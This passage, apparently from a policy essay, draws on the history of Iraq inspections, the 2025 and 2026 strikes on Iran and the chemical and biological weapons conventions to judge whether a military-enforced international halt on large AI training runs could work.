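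Iraq resisted most of this, and the Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, a chronology of the inspections, shows what threats of force could achieve. In September 1991 Iraqi officials took back documents that inspectors had seized, but returned them four days later, after the Security Council threatened military action. In January 1993 Iraq barred UNSCOM's aircraft, then relented after coalition air strikes. But in July 1992, when inspectors wanted to enter the agriculture ministry, only the United States threatened force. Iraq held out for three weeks and then got a deal that kept American, British and French inspectors out of the building. In 1996 the Council demanded access without making a threat, and Iraq blocked another inspection the next day.

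Iraq seems to have given way faster when the Council was united, though a few standoffs can't prove a pattern. SIPRI's *The United Nations Special Commission and the Iraq Action Team* also credits the Council's steady support and "sometimes threatening language" for the nuclear inspectors' success.

Despite the inspectors' access, Iraq denied for four years that it had a biological weapons program. It admitted to offensive research in July 1995, when inspectors confronted it with evidence, but still denied making weapons. The following month Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, defected. Iraqi officials, afraid of what he would reveal, led inspectors to hundreds of thousands of pages of documents on his farm.

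By then the Council was increasingly divided. Russia, France and China wanted to relax the sanctions, which were hurting Iraqi civilians. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, implied that the United States would keep the sanctions until Saddam was gone, even if Iraq disarmed. After that Saddam had little reason to cooperate except fear of an attack. Pauly found the same mistake in other failed threats, where the target expected to suffer whether or not it complied.

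Late in 1997 Iraq closed eight "presidential sites" to inspectors. The United States assembled forces in the region, and Diamond and Leklem write in *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites* that by February 1998 an attack was possibly only days away. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, flew to Baghdad and obtained a promise of access. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, reported that he called the deal an example of diplomacy "backed by force". Inspectors visited the eight sites without trouble, but in August Iraq stopped cooperating again.

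In November Iraq backed down when an American and British attack was about to begin, but it soon broke its word. The inspectors left on 16 December, and three days of bombing began hours later. *Shifting Priorities* (Scoblic and Rice, 2000) reports that Iraq then declared the inspections over and that the Council needed a year of negotiations to agree on a new inspection body. No weapons inspectors with full powers worked in Iraq for almost four years. The threat of bombing had helped keep inspectors in the country for seven years, but carrying it out ended their work.

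Inspectors backed by force did more than either the 1981 raid or the 1991 bombing, which is the best evidence in the Iraqi record for supporters of a halt. But Iraq had just lost a war, couldn't trade freely and had American aircraft overhead. A coalition might be able to put a small country in that position over AI, but not China or Russia. The coalition would also have to intend to keep its promise to leave the target alone once it complied.

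### The invasion

In 1991 Iraq hid part of its arsenal. It declared 48 missiles and kept back 85 working ones, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). In March 1992 Iraq admitted this and said it had secretly destroyed the hidden weapons the previous summer. UNSCOM complained that this "extensive unilateral and secret destruction" left nobody able to check how much was gone (quoted in Britain's official Iraq Inquiry). In 1999 a UN panel concluded that inspectors had eliminated "the bulk" of the banned programs, but the weapons Iraq couldn't account for might have been either destroyed or still hidden.

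American intelligence agencies had missed Iraq's nuclear program in 1983 and underestimated it before the Gulf War, which probably made analysts more willing to believe that Iraq was hiding weapons programs. In October 2002 the agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including perhaps 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent, and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The nuclear judgment relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought the tubes were for uranium centrifuges. Energy Department experts, who knew more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for rockets, and the experts were right. Much of the evidence for biological weapons came from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

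The threat of invasion got inspectors back into Iraq in November 2002. Over the next few months they carried out about 1,000 inspections without finding convincing evidence of banned weapons, according to the Acronym Institute. They did find about a dozen empty chemical warheads and some missiles that slightly exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began to destroy under supervision. On 7 March 2003, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that his inspectors had seen no sign of a revived nuclear program and that documents about alleged Iraqi uranium purchases in Niger were forgeries. Hans Blix, who led the other inspectors, asked for a few more months, but the invasion began thirteen days later.

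The claim that started the war was false, although Saddam was a dangerous ruler with a long record of lying. Four American teams searched for the weapons. In 2004 the last of them, the Iraq Survey Group, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had probably destroyed its chemical stockpile the same year. Troops later found several thousand chemical shells made before 1991. The survey group also concluded that Saddam hoped to restart some programs once sanctions ended, and that he had stayed vague about his weapons partly to frighten Iran.

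Better intelligence might not have prevented the invasion. Before George W. Bush became president, Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM, gave him a reassuring account of Iraq's weapons, and Responsible Statecraft (2023) reports that Bush was "clearly displeased". Bush's government had other reasons to want Saddam gone. A coalition enforcing a halt would have to guard against both honest mistakes and governments that want to believe faulty intelligence. MIRI's draft bans using an attack as a pretext for regime change, but it lets the attacker judge its own evidence.

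Before the war, Ekéus and Jessica Mathews, then head of the Carnegie Endowment, proposed a middle course in which a multinational force, backed by the Council, would make sure inspectors could go where they wanted. This would have been risky, and Iraq might have fought the force. But if it had worked, it would have established the truth about Iraq's weapons before anyone invaded.

Braut-Hegghammer later wrote in an opinion article on Iran that bombing Iraq between the two wars achieved little, that containment fell apart and that the invasion was a disaster. Her judgment of containment seems too harsh. Political support for it was crumbling, but Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and no nuclear program when the United States invaded.

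### How many people died

Estimates of the war's death toll vary widely. Three projects using different methods put the number of violent deaths from the start of the war to the summer of 2006 at about 48,000, 151,000 and 601,000.

The lowest figure comes from Iraq Body Count, which records civilian deaths from news reports and checks them against sources such as morgue records. It misses unreported deaths, so its count is best read as a minimum for civilians. Its count for the whole period since 2003 is now around 200,000.

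The other two come from household surveys. Interviewers ask families in randomly chosen neighbourhoods who has died and when, and researchers scale up the answers to the whole country. The Iraq Family Health Survey, which the Iraqi government ran with the World Health Organization, covered 9,345 households and estimated 151,000 violent deaths, with a range of 104,000 to 223,000. Interviewers couldn't reach the most dangerous areas, so researchers estimated deaths there from Iraq Body Count's data. Some families may also have hidden violent deaths from a government survey.

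In a 2006 Lancet paper, Gilbert Burnham and colleagues counted deaths from all causes and found that the yearly death rate had risen from 5.5 to 13.3 per 1,000 people after the invasion. In a country of about 26 million, 7.8 extra deaths per 1,000 for a little over three years comes to roughly 650,000, and they attributed about 601,000 of these to violence. But they visited only 1,849 households, which reported about 300 violent deaths in that period, so each reported death represented about 2,000 in the final figure. A few unrepresentative neighbourhoods could therefore distort the result badly. An association of American pollsters later censured Burnham for refusing to release details of the method.

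The government survey is probably the best guide to those three years, because its sample was five times as large. The war continued after that, and in 2011 Amy Hagopian and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households and estimated about 460,000 extra deaths from all causes since the invasion, again with a very wide margin of error. Most of the dead were victims of the insurgency and civil war that followed, which few of the invasion's planners expected.

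An airstrike on a data center would not normally lead to anything like this. The Osirak raid killed eleven people, and Iraq was too busy fighting Iran to respond. But if a coalition bombed a site and then suspected hidden replacements, it would have to choose, as Washington did in Iraq, between living with the doubt and taking over the country to settle it. Supporters of a halt would find the doubt much harder to live with, because they couldn't tolerate even one failure.

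### Whether a data center is easier to judge

Supporters of a halt answer that AI training is much harder to hide than a stock of nerve gas. Scher and colleagues rely on this when they propose moving chips into monitored facilities. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs around 150 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Iraq's missing weapons, if they had existed, would have fitted into a few warehouses with no power supply.

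This is a good answer for the largest sites. An intelligence agency is unlikely to report a 150-megawatt data center that doesn't exist, and other governments could check its claim with commercial satellite pictures, so a defector like Curveball couldn't do as much damage.

It is less convincing near the draft's limits. A thousand H100s, enough for a run of 10²⁴ operations in a little over three weeks, need only about 1.5 megawatts, roughly as much as a large hospital. From outside, their building could look like an ordinary data center or a small factory. Suppose sales records show that a country bought 50,000 chips, but inspectors can find only 45,000. The other 5,000 may have failed or been resold without papers, or they may be in a basement, where they could finish the same run in under five days. Iraq similarly could not prove that its missiles and shells were gone, which helped convince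 other governments that it still had them.

Finding a site doesn't establish what it is for. French engineers were building Osirak and inspectors had access to it, yet estimates of how much plutonium it could make differed by a factor of eight. American agencies knew what the aluminium tubes Iraq had ordered looked like but disagreed about their purpose. A satellite can show that a data center is operating, but not whether it is training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

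The draft avoids part of this difficulty by banning training runs above a fixed size, whatever their purpose, which inspectors on site could check. But a state that has never joined has no inspectors, and the draft gives it no right to answer the charge against it. In March 2003 inspectors in Iraq were reporting that they could find nothing, but the invasion went ahead.

A better rule would forbid attacking any site that inspectors can enter freely, even in a state that hasn't joined the agreement. Inspections might take too long, since Blix wanted months and a training run may need only weeks. The accused state could address this by switching the cluster off while inspectors work. Other governments could check from outside that a large site's power was off, and an innocent owner would lose only some computing time.

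## Iran, 2025 and 2026: force against a state inside the treaty

Iran has belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970. IAEA inspectors were in the country on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. The United States joined the bombing nine days later, and supporters of an AI halt soon cited the American strikes as a precedent. MIRI published its draft agreement that November, and a second, much larger war began three months later.

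### The 2015 agreement and its collapse

Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant when its opponents exposed the project in 2002. The IAEA and Western governments think Iran also had an organised weapons program until 2003, though Iran has always said its intentions were peaceful. Sanctions, sabotage and the murder of several scientists slowed enrichment but did not stop it.

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, which is enough for a power station, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and gave inspectors more access than the treaty requires. In return the other governments lifted most of their nuclear sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran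 would need about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

Critics, especially in Israel, objected that the main limits would expire after ten to fifteen years and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed them. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60% and restricted inspectors' access.

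The agreement's most powerful enforcer was therefore the first country to abandon it. An AI halt would have the same weakness. A government that gives up its chips in return for trade needs some reason to believe the next American president or Chinese leader will keep the bargain. Iran complied and got the sanctions back anyway, and according to Pauly, threats stop working when a state is punished even if it complies.

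In March 2025 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. In May the IAEA reported that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at three sites, mostly in the early 2000s, and had never properly explained it. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in twenty years. The board delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council to leave room for diplomacy, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June.

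On the day of the IAEA board's vote, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to see it the next day, but Israel began bombing before the visit, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel's attack was preventive in the sense used here, though Israel called it pre-emptive. Iran had no bomb, and the United States, Israel's closest ally, saw no sign that Iran had decided to build one.

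Israeli aircraft hit the enrichment plant at Natanz, the uranium conversion works at Isfahan, an unfinished reactor at Arak and several centrifuge workshops. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists and many of Iran's top commanders, and bombed the state broadcaster and a prison in Tehran. Israel had no bomb that could reach the enrichment plant at Fordow, which is inside a mountain. On 22 June American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan.

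Trump announced that night that the sites had been "obliterated". A leaked first assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's program by a few months. The CIA's director said that some facilities would take years to rebuild, and in July the Pentagon's estimate of the delay was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

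Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. Another Fordow would take years to build, but a country with centrifuges in storage could set up a small hall much sooner. Reuters describes Iran's older enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged, and hardly anyone now disputes this. But International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) reports that officials were still arguing over the extent of the damage in November 2026, and no inspector has been inside to check.

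The Iranian government counted 1,060 dead. The US-based group Human Rights Activists in Iran counted 1,190, and identified 436 of them as civilians and 435 as military. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and killed at least 28 people. It retaliated for the American raid by firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar, but it gave warning first and killed nobody. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

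The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in one night, and Iran chose a mostly symbolic response. If events had ended there, supporters of an AI halt would have had a fairly good precedent.

However, Iran immediately suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left in early July. Iran later let them visit some undamaged facilities but never the bombed ones. The agency's guidelines call for a monthly check on uranium enriched as highly as Iran's, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By November 2026 the agency had gone seventeen months without one. AP reports that inspectors still visit only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel.

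Each side blames the other for this. At a board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Grossi told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran's envoy replied that this reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim (Press TV, the state broadcaster, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

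Grossi is right about the law, because nothing in the treaty lets a member shut out inspectors after an air raid. But Iran also has reason to fear that inspectors' reports could help an attacker, since they record where the uranium is and how well the building has survived. Iran complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and asked the agency to keep its findings confidential. Members of an AI halt would have to declare the location of every large cluster to the governments most likely to bomb one, and what happened to Iran might make them less willing to do so.

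### The war that began in February 2026

On 28 February 2026, during another round of nuclear talks, the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes across Iran. The first wave killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. AP lists the other targets as Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile and drone launch sites, and military airfields.

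Trump said that day that the purpose was regime change. He cited the danger of an Iranian bomb, but also the killing of protesters that winter, Iran's support for Hamas and Hezbollah, and the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. He and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called on Iranians to overthrow their government. Iranians did not do so, and Khamenei was succeeded by his son Mojtaba. The United States later narrowed its aims to a nuclear deal and the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, which had been open before the war.

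The bombing hit nuclear sites, including Natanz, within the first few days, but few of the reasons Trump gave for the war related to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

On the first day, American cruise missiles struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, in daylight and killed 156 people, including 120 of its pupils. Officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to press reports summarised in Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. The strike hit the school even though the United States has better intelligence than any other country that might enforce a halt.

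Counts of the people killed in Iran in 2026 differ by a factor of two. In June, Iran's judiciary put the toll at 3,519, according to Anadolu's *ABD ve İsrail’in İran’a saldırılarında 3 bin 519 kişinin hayatını kaybettiği açıklandı*. Hengaw, a Kurdish human rights group, puts it at 7,650, and Israel's army at 6,000. In November an Iranian official said the two wars together had killed nearly 7,200 people, including 623 children, according to Press TV's *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026). If about 1,060 of them died in 2025, the official toll for 2026 is now a little over 6,000. Renewed fighting since July probably explains some of the increase. All of these sources have an interest in the number, but even the lowest count is about three times the toll of the earlier war.

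Iran didn't limit its retaliation this time. It fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and civilian targets in the Gulf states. Several Gulf states then attacked Iran. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, which caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record. Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally, joined the fighting in March, and Israel invaded southern Lebanon. The Lebanese health ministry has counted more than 4,300 deaths. In September the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, began their own offensive.

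A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum on 17 June. It required Iran at minimum to dilute its enriched uranium and waived American sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says the memorandum ended the war, but also reports that Vice President JD Vance later wrote to Tehran proposing talks on ending the war. Fighting resumed on 8 July, and an American naval blockade has been in force since the following week.

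On 1 December Trump told reporters that "we don't think we need an agreement any longer", according to Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026), while Netanyahu pressed for further attacks. Iranian officials were threatening to respond to the blockade, and Iran's military reported new tanker explosions in the strait, according to CGTN's *Trump says US no longer seeking Iran agreement* (2026).

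### What is known of the uranium

Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the bombing started in June 2025. Grossi has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that Iran doesn't have a bomb.

A simple bomb needs about 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. Making that takes roughly 44 kilograms enriched to 60%, if the centrifuges leave waste that is still enriched to 20%, so 440.9 kilograms would be enough for about ten bombs.

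Most of the work in enrichment comes at the start, because natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235 and centrifuges have to process a lot of it. By the standard formula for enrichment work, uranium enriched to 60% has had about 99% of the work needed to reach 90%. A single group of 174 of Iran's better centrifuges, which would fit in a small industrial building, could finish enriching enough for one bomb in about three weeks. Iran would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working weapon, which would probably take months or longer.

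This makes the new plant at Isfahan important. The IAEA reported in November 2026 that it didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels under the Isfahan complex, where the agency thinks Iran keeps much of its enriched uranium. The agency also reported regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance. The Arms Control Association presumes the agency is worried about Iran moving uranium to the new plant, but the traffic could also be for repair work.

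Iran says it will not send its enriched uranium abroad, and its security chief repeated this in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. In 2015, Iran gave up a much larger amount of less enriched uranium without being bombed.

Iran has not left the treaty. In September 2026 a member of parliament proposed withdrawal, arguing that membership had brought only harm. A colleague on the national security committee said that Iran would stay in, on instructions from above, and that he thought it should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). Saddam Hussein's chief physicist gave him similar advice after Osirak. On 23 November the committee's chairman said that members were ready to pass an emergency withdrawal law, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана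 готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026).

Iran also told the IAEA in November that it was firmly committed to resuming full safeguards when conditions allow. So the bombing hasn't yet driven Iran out of the treaty, though many people predicted it would. But a member that admits inspectors to only one power station gives the other members little of what they joined for.

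### Whether force delayed a bomb

Defenders of the strikes say the attacks delayed an Iranian bomb and caused no nuclear war. In June 2025 Iran had a uranium stockpile from which it could have made enough weapons-grade material for a bomb within weeks, and no country without nuclear weapons has any civilian need for such a stockpile. The sites where Iran could have made weapons-grade uranium on a large scale are in ruins, and many of its nuclear scientists are dead. Iran has not tested a nuclear weapon. In November Trump said he would bomb Iran again because "long term, it's the only answer".

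The opposing account is that the attackers punished a state under inspection, ended the inspection and started a larger war. Before June 2025 the IAEA could report Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but now it can't say where the uranium is. Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons and, according to American agencies, had not reversed it. On this account, his successor has more reason to want them, because he lost his father to the attack and has seen that nobody bombs North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.

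Both accounts leave something out. Iran was under inspection, but it had been restricting the inspectors for four years and had just been found in breach. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to use, so the absence of a nuclear war is very weak evidence of what would follow the same strike on a nuclear-armed state.

The absence of an Iranian bomb doesn't settle much yet either. A country that had been badly set back would have none by December 2026, and neither, quite possibly, would one that had decided in March to build a bomb in secret. Better evidence would have to come from inside Iran:

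- An inventory of the uranium at Isfahan. If the containers are still there with their seals intact, or lie buried under rubble, the delay is real. If some are missing, the bombing turned material that inspectors could watch into material that nobody can.
- The state of the new enrichment plant and of any centrifuges in storage. A working hall would cut the delay to weeks, whatever happened at Fordow.
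- Records of what Iran's leaders decided, and when. An order to build a bomb from before June 2025 would greatly strengthen the case for the strikes, and an order given afterwards would suggest that they caused what they were meant to prevent. For Iraq, this kind of evidence took more than twenty years to emerge.

The behaviour of other countries would also help, especially if treaty members began to keep inspectors away from sites an enemy might want to bomb.

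Based on what is known now, the critics seem to have the stronger argument about 2026. The second war did further damage to a program whose main plants were already wrecked, and it didn't remove the uranium. The June 2025 strikes are harder to judge. They may have delayed the program by a year or two, and Iran might not have accepted any agreement that Washington would sign. But they destroyed the part of the program that Iran needed for a large arsenal. For a first bomb, it needs the uranium, a few hundred centrifuges and privacy, and the strikes gave it privacy.

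A coalition that bombed a member of an AI halt would face the same trade-off. A thousand H100 chips, enough for a training run at the draft's limit, come in 125 servers weighing around 16 tonnes in total. A few lorries could move them before the attack, and afterwards the member would have little reason to tell inspectors where they went.

### How the wars compare with the draft's limits

Under MIRI's draft, military action would be a last resort, with narrow targets and no regime change, and would end once the threat was gone. The American part of the June 2025 campaign came close to meeting these limits. It hit three nuclear sites, and the defence secretary said publicly that regime change was not the goal, although Trump publicly raised the possibility the same day. Israel's part was much broader. In 2026 the two governments abandoned nearly all of these limits within hours.

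Talks were under way before each war, so neither was a last resort in the ordinary sense. But the draft lets a party skip the gentler steps in an emergency, and both attackers said they faced one.

The promise to stop is the weakest of the limits. Once inspectors have left, nobody can confirm that the dangerous work has ceased or that the target has given up its hardware, so only the attacker's opinion remains. In June 2025 Trump said that the program no longer existed. Eight months later he told Congress that Iran had restarted it, and four days after that he attacked. No outside body could determine which statement was true.

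Supporters of a halt can reply that their draft agreement bound no one in either war. Under a halt, China would be a partner of the United States and would strongly object to an American war for regime change. An agreement about computing power would also not authorize anyone to settle by force a dispute that dates back to 1979.

This would be more reassuring if the draft required China's consent, but it lets any party act alone. The party most likely to act is a state with other grievances against the target country, and once it attacks, those grievances affect which sites it strikes.

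The 2026 war has also made the threat of enforcement less believable. The Pentagon puts the war's cost at $48.3 billion so far. Vance blamed it for the Republicans' defeat in the November elections, and the Arms Control Association expects opposition in both parties to discourage Trump from escalating again. A future holdout could conclude that the United States will bomb a country without nuclear weapons, but that American voters will not tolerate the consequences for long. If it has an equivalent of the Strait of Hormuz, such as a factory the world's chipmakers can't do without, it may decide to wait the Americans out.

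## The bans on chemical and biological weapons

According to the parity reply, nonproliferation rests on coercion. The strongest version of the reply extends this claim to every binding regime, so a single clear exception would refute that version. The ban on biological weapons is the most likely exception.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Nearly 190 states have promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons. The convention created no inspectorate, and a handful of officials in Geneva administer it. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia complained in 2022 about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

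Negotiators spent six years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. A working group set up in 2022 is now revisiting the subject. In August 2026 its members were still working out what a discussion of verification might cover, according to CBW Events, a service that reports on the meetings. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the next session for 7 December.

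Most members seem to comply even though nobody checks. The American government accuses Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive programs, and apartheid South Africa ran a small one in the 1980s. Few people suspect more than a handful of other members.

Self-interest explains much of this. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to, partly because officials saw little military use for them. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* also cites political pressure over American use of tear gas and Agent Orange in Vietnam. The convention also promises members help with peaceful biology, but *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that each state decides for itself what that requires.

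None of these reasons involves coercion. Fear of nuclear retaliation deters a government from using biological weapons but not from keeping them, so it doesn't explain why states obey the ban on possession. If a supporter of the bold claim takes "binding" to mean "backed by coercion", the claim becomes true by definition and useless as an argument about AI. In the ordinary sense, the convention binds its members, many of which have made the forbidden work a crime at home. So a treaty can bind most states without force, at least when they have little use for what it bans.

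An AI halt could work the same way if leaders came to agree with Browne that ASI would harm whoever built it. But companies earn a great deal of money from AI, which they never did from weaponised anthrax.

### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and was one of three governments that kept its official copies, but it was also expanding its own biological weapons program. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to expand it to between 1969 and 1971. The files are still secret, so his account of the motives relies mainly on interviews with scientists and their memoirs.

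Soviet biology lagged behind the West's, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering. He supposedly said the party would never pay for new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing biological weapons program, had to persuade colleagues who thought such weapons were pointless in a nuclear age. Claims that the Americans were secretly working on genetically engineered weapons helped both men.

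Many Soviet officials may have believed those claims. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research center, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons. The United States had itself encouraged this suspicion. In a history summarised in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe an American disinformation campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied that a hidden program existed, which they call "a horrendous mistake".

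The Soviet program became the largest in history. Biopreparat, its nominally civilian branch, employed 30,000 to 40,000 people, and the program's scientists worked on antibiotic-resistant plague and on viruses that combined genes from different species. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the program's real size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

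President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had broken the convention, and ordered it shut down. The United States and Britain were still challenging Russia about it in 1993, according to *Nuclear blindness*, and Western experts could not get into the military laboratories. Russia now says the offensive program never existed.

### Whether a threat would have stopped it

For most of the time the program ran, nobody knew enough about it to make a specific threat. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on the program in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". The United States could have announced in 1972 that it would bomb any violator, but the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and would hardly have believed the threat. When the Americans and British learned the truth, they pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private because they needed his cooperation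 on many other issues.

If Moscow had believed an American threat, it might have made things worse. Soviet scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they thought the biological weapons were meant for killing the survivors of a nuclear war, or for use against China's huge population. Generals planning for such wars would probably have taken an American ultimatum as a reason to speed up the weapons program.

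Economic pressure was more likely to work. Zilinskas quotes Leonid Brezhnev as telling the Politburo in 1971, "We need their credits, their agriculture, and their technology." The United States could have withheld all three if it had had proof of the program, but it had none because the convention gave it no right to inspect Soviet facilities.

The biological ban therefore failed badly against a determined great power, and military enforcement could not have prevented this. Inspections might have helped by exposing the Soviet laboratories and by giving Soviet officials better evidence that the American ones had closed. The inspections in MIRI's draft look far more useful than Article XII against a violator as powerful as the Soviet Union.

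### How the chemical ban works

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has many of the verification and enforcement measures that the biological convention lacks. All but four countries belong to it. A new member has 30 days to declare its weapons and the plants that made them, and must then destroy both under the supervision of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Because many ingredients of nerve gas have civilian uses, inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories. Members may not sell the most dangerous chemicals to non-members, which is a mild form of coercion.

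The convention's boldest provision is the challenge inspection, which lets any member demand a search of any site in another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's council can stop the search. The state may get as little as 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival. But it may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation, and it has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the site's perimeter.

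No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would look foolish and might face a demand for an inspection in return. The inspections at 24 hours' notice in MIRI's draft could go unused for the same reasons.

If a member breaks the rules, the others can suspend its rights, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and refer grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. As in the nuclear treaty, no article provides for military action.

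Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and Russia and the United States held more than nine tenths of it. All of it had been destroyed by July 2023, which Britain's representative welcomed that autumn (Roper, *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*). Russia and the United States both missed the final deadline of April 2012, the United States by eleven years. Uzumcu (2024), who headed the OPCW at the time, recalls that there was no legal basis for an extension. After fierce debates, the members let the big possessors continue destroying their weapons past the deadline in return for more transparency. That was sensible, since both were plainly getting rid of the weapons and a threat would have achieved nothing.

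The total covers only what governments declared. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. In March 2018, someone used a Russian-designed nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. Britain and its allies expelled diplomats and imposed sanctions, but did not threaten to bomb a Russian laboratory.

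### Syria joins under threat

Syria did not join the chemical weapons ban until 2013. On 21 August that year, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, puts the death toll at about 1,400. President Obama, who had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line" a year earlier, threatened air strikes.

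The threat soon looked less likely to be carried out, as Britain's parliament voted against taking part and Obama asked Congress for an approval it seemed likely to refuse. Then Russia, Syria's main ally, proposed that Bashar al-Assad give up his arsenal, and Syria joined the convention 24 days after the attack. It joined under Russian and American pressure and to avert the strikes, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). The Security Council then voted unanimously to make the disarmament compulsory, but left any punishment to a later vote, which Russia could veto.

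Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It also declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to the Middle East website al-bab (2025). Foreign ships removed the chemicals during a civil war, taking the last of them in June 2014, and an American vessel neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous at sea. Inspectors have since confirmed that all the chemicals shipped out and all 27 declared production plants were destroyed.

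Air strikes could hardly have done as much, because bombing a store of nerve agent can spread it to people nearby. American planners would probably have targeted airfields and headquarters instead and left most of the chemicals in place.

The threat therefore brought a weak holdout into a treaty without a war, even though nobody could be sure Obama would carry it out. This is the best precedent that supporters of military enforcement have, but the conditions were favourable. Assad could meet the demand and still keep his army and his rule, and his protector wanted him to accept. The United States also called off the attack as agreed, and Pauly thinks many failed threats lack that kind of assurance. A small state with one imported cluster and a worried Chinese patron might respond similarly.

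### What Syria kept

By 2014 inspectors could not confirm that Assad's declaration of his chemical weapons was complete. In March 2017 his air force dropped sarin on Ltamenah, in northern Syria. As al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out, the government had either hidden some sarin or gone back to making it.

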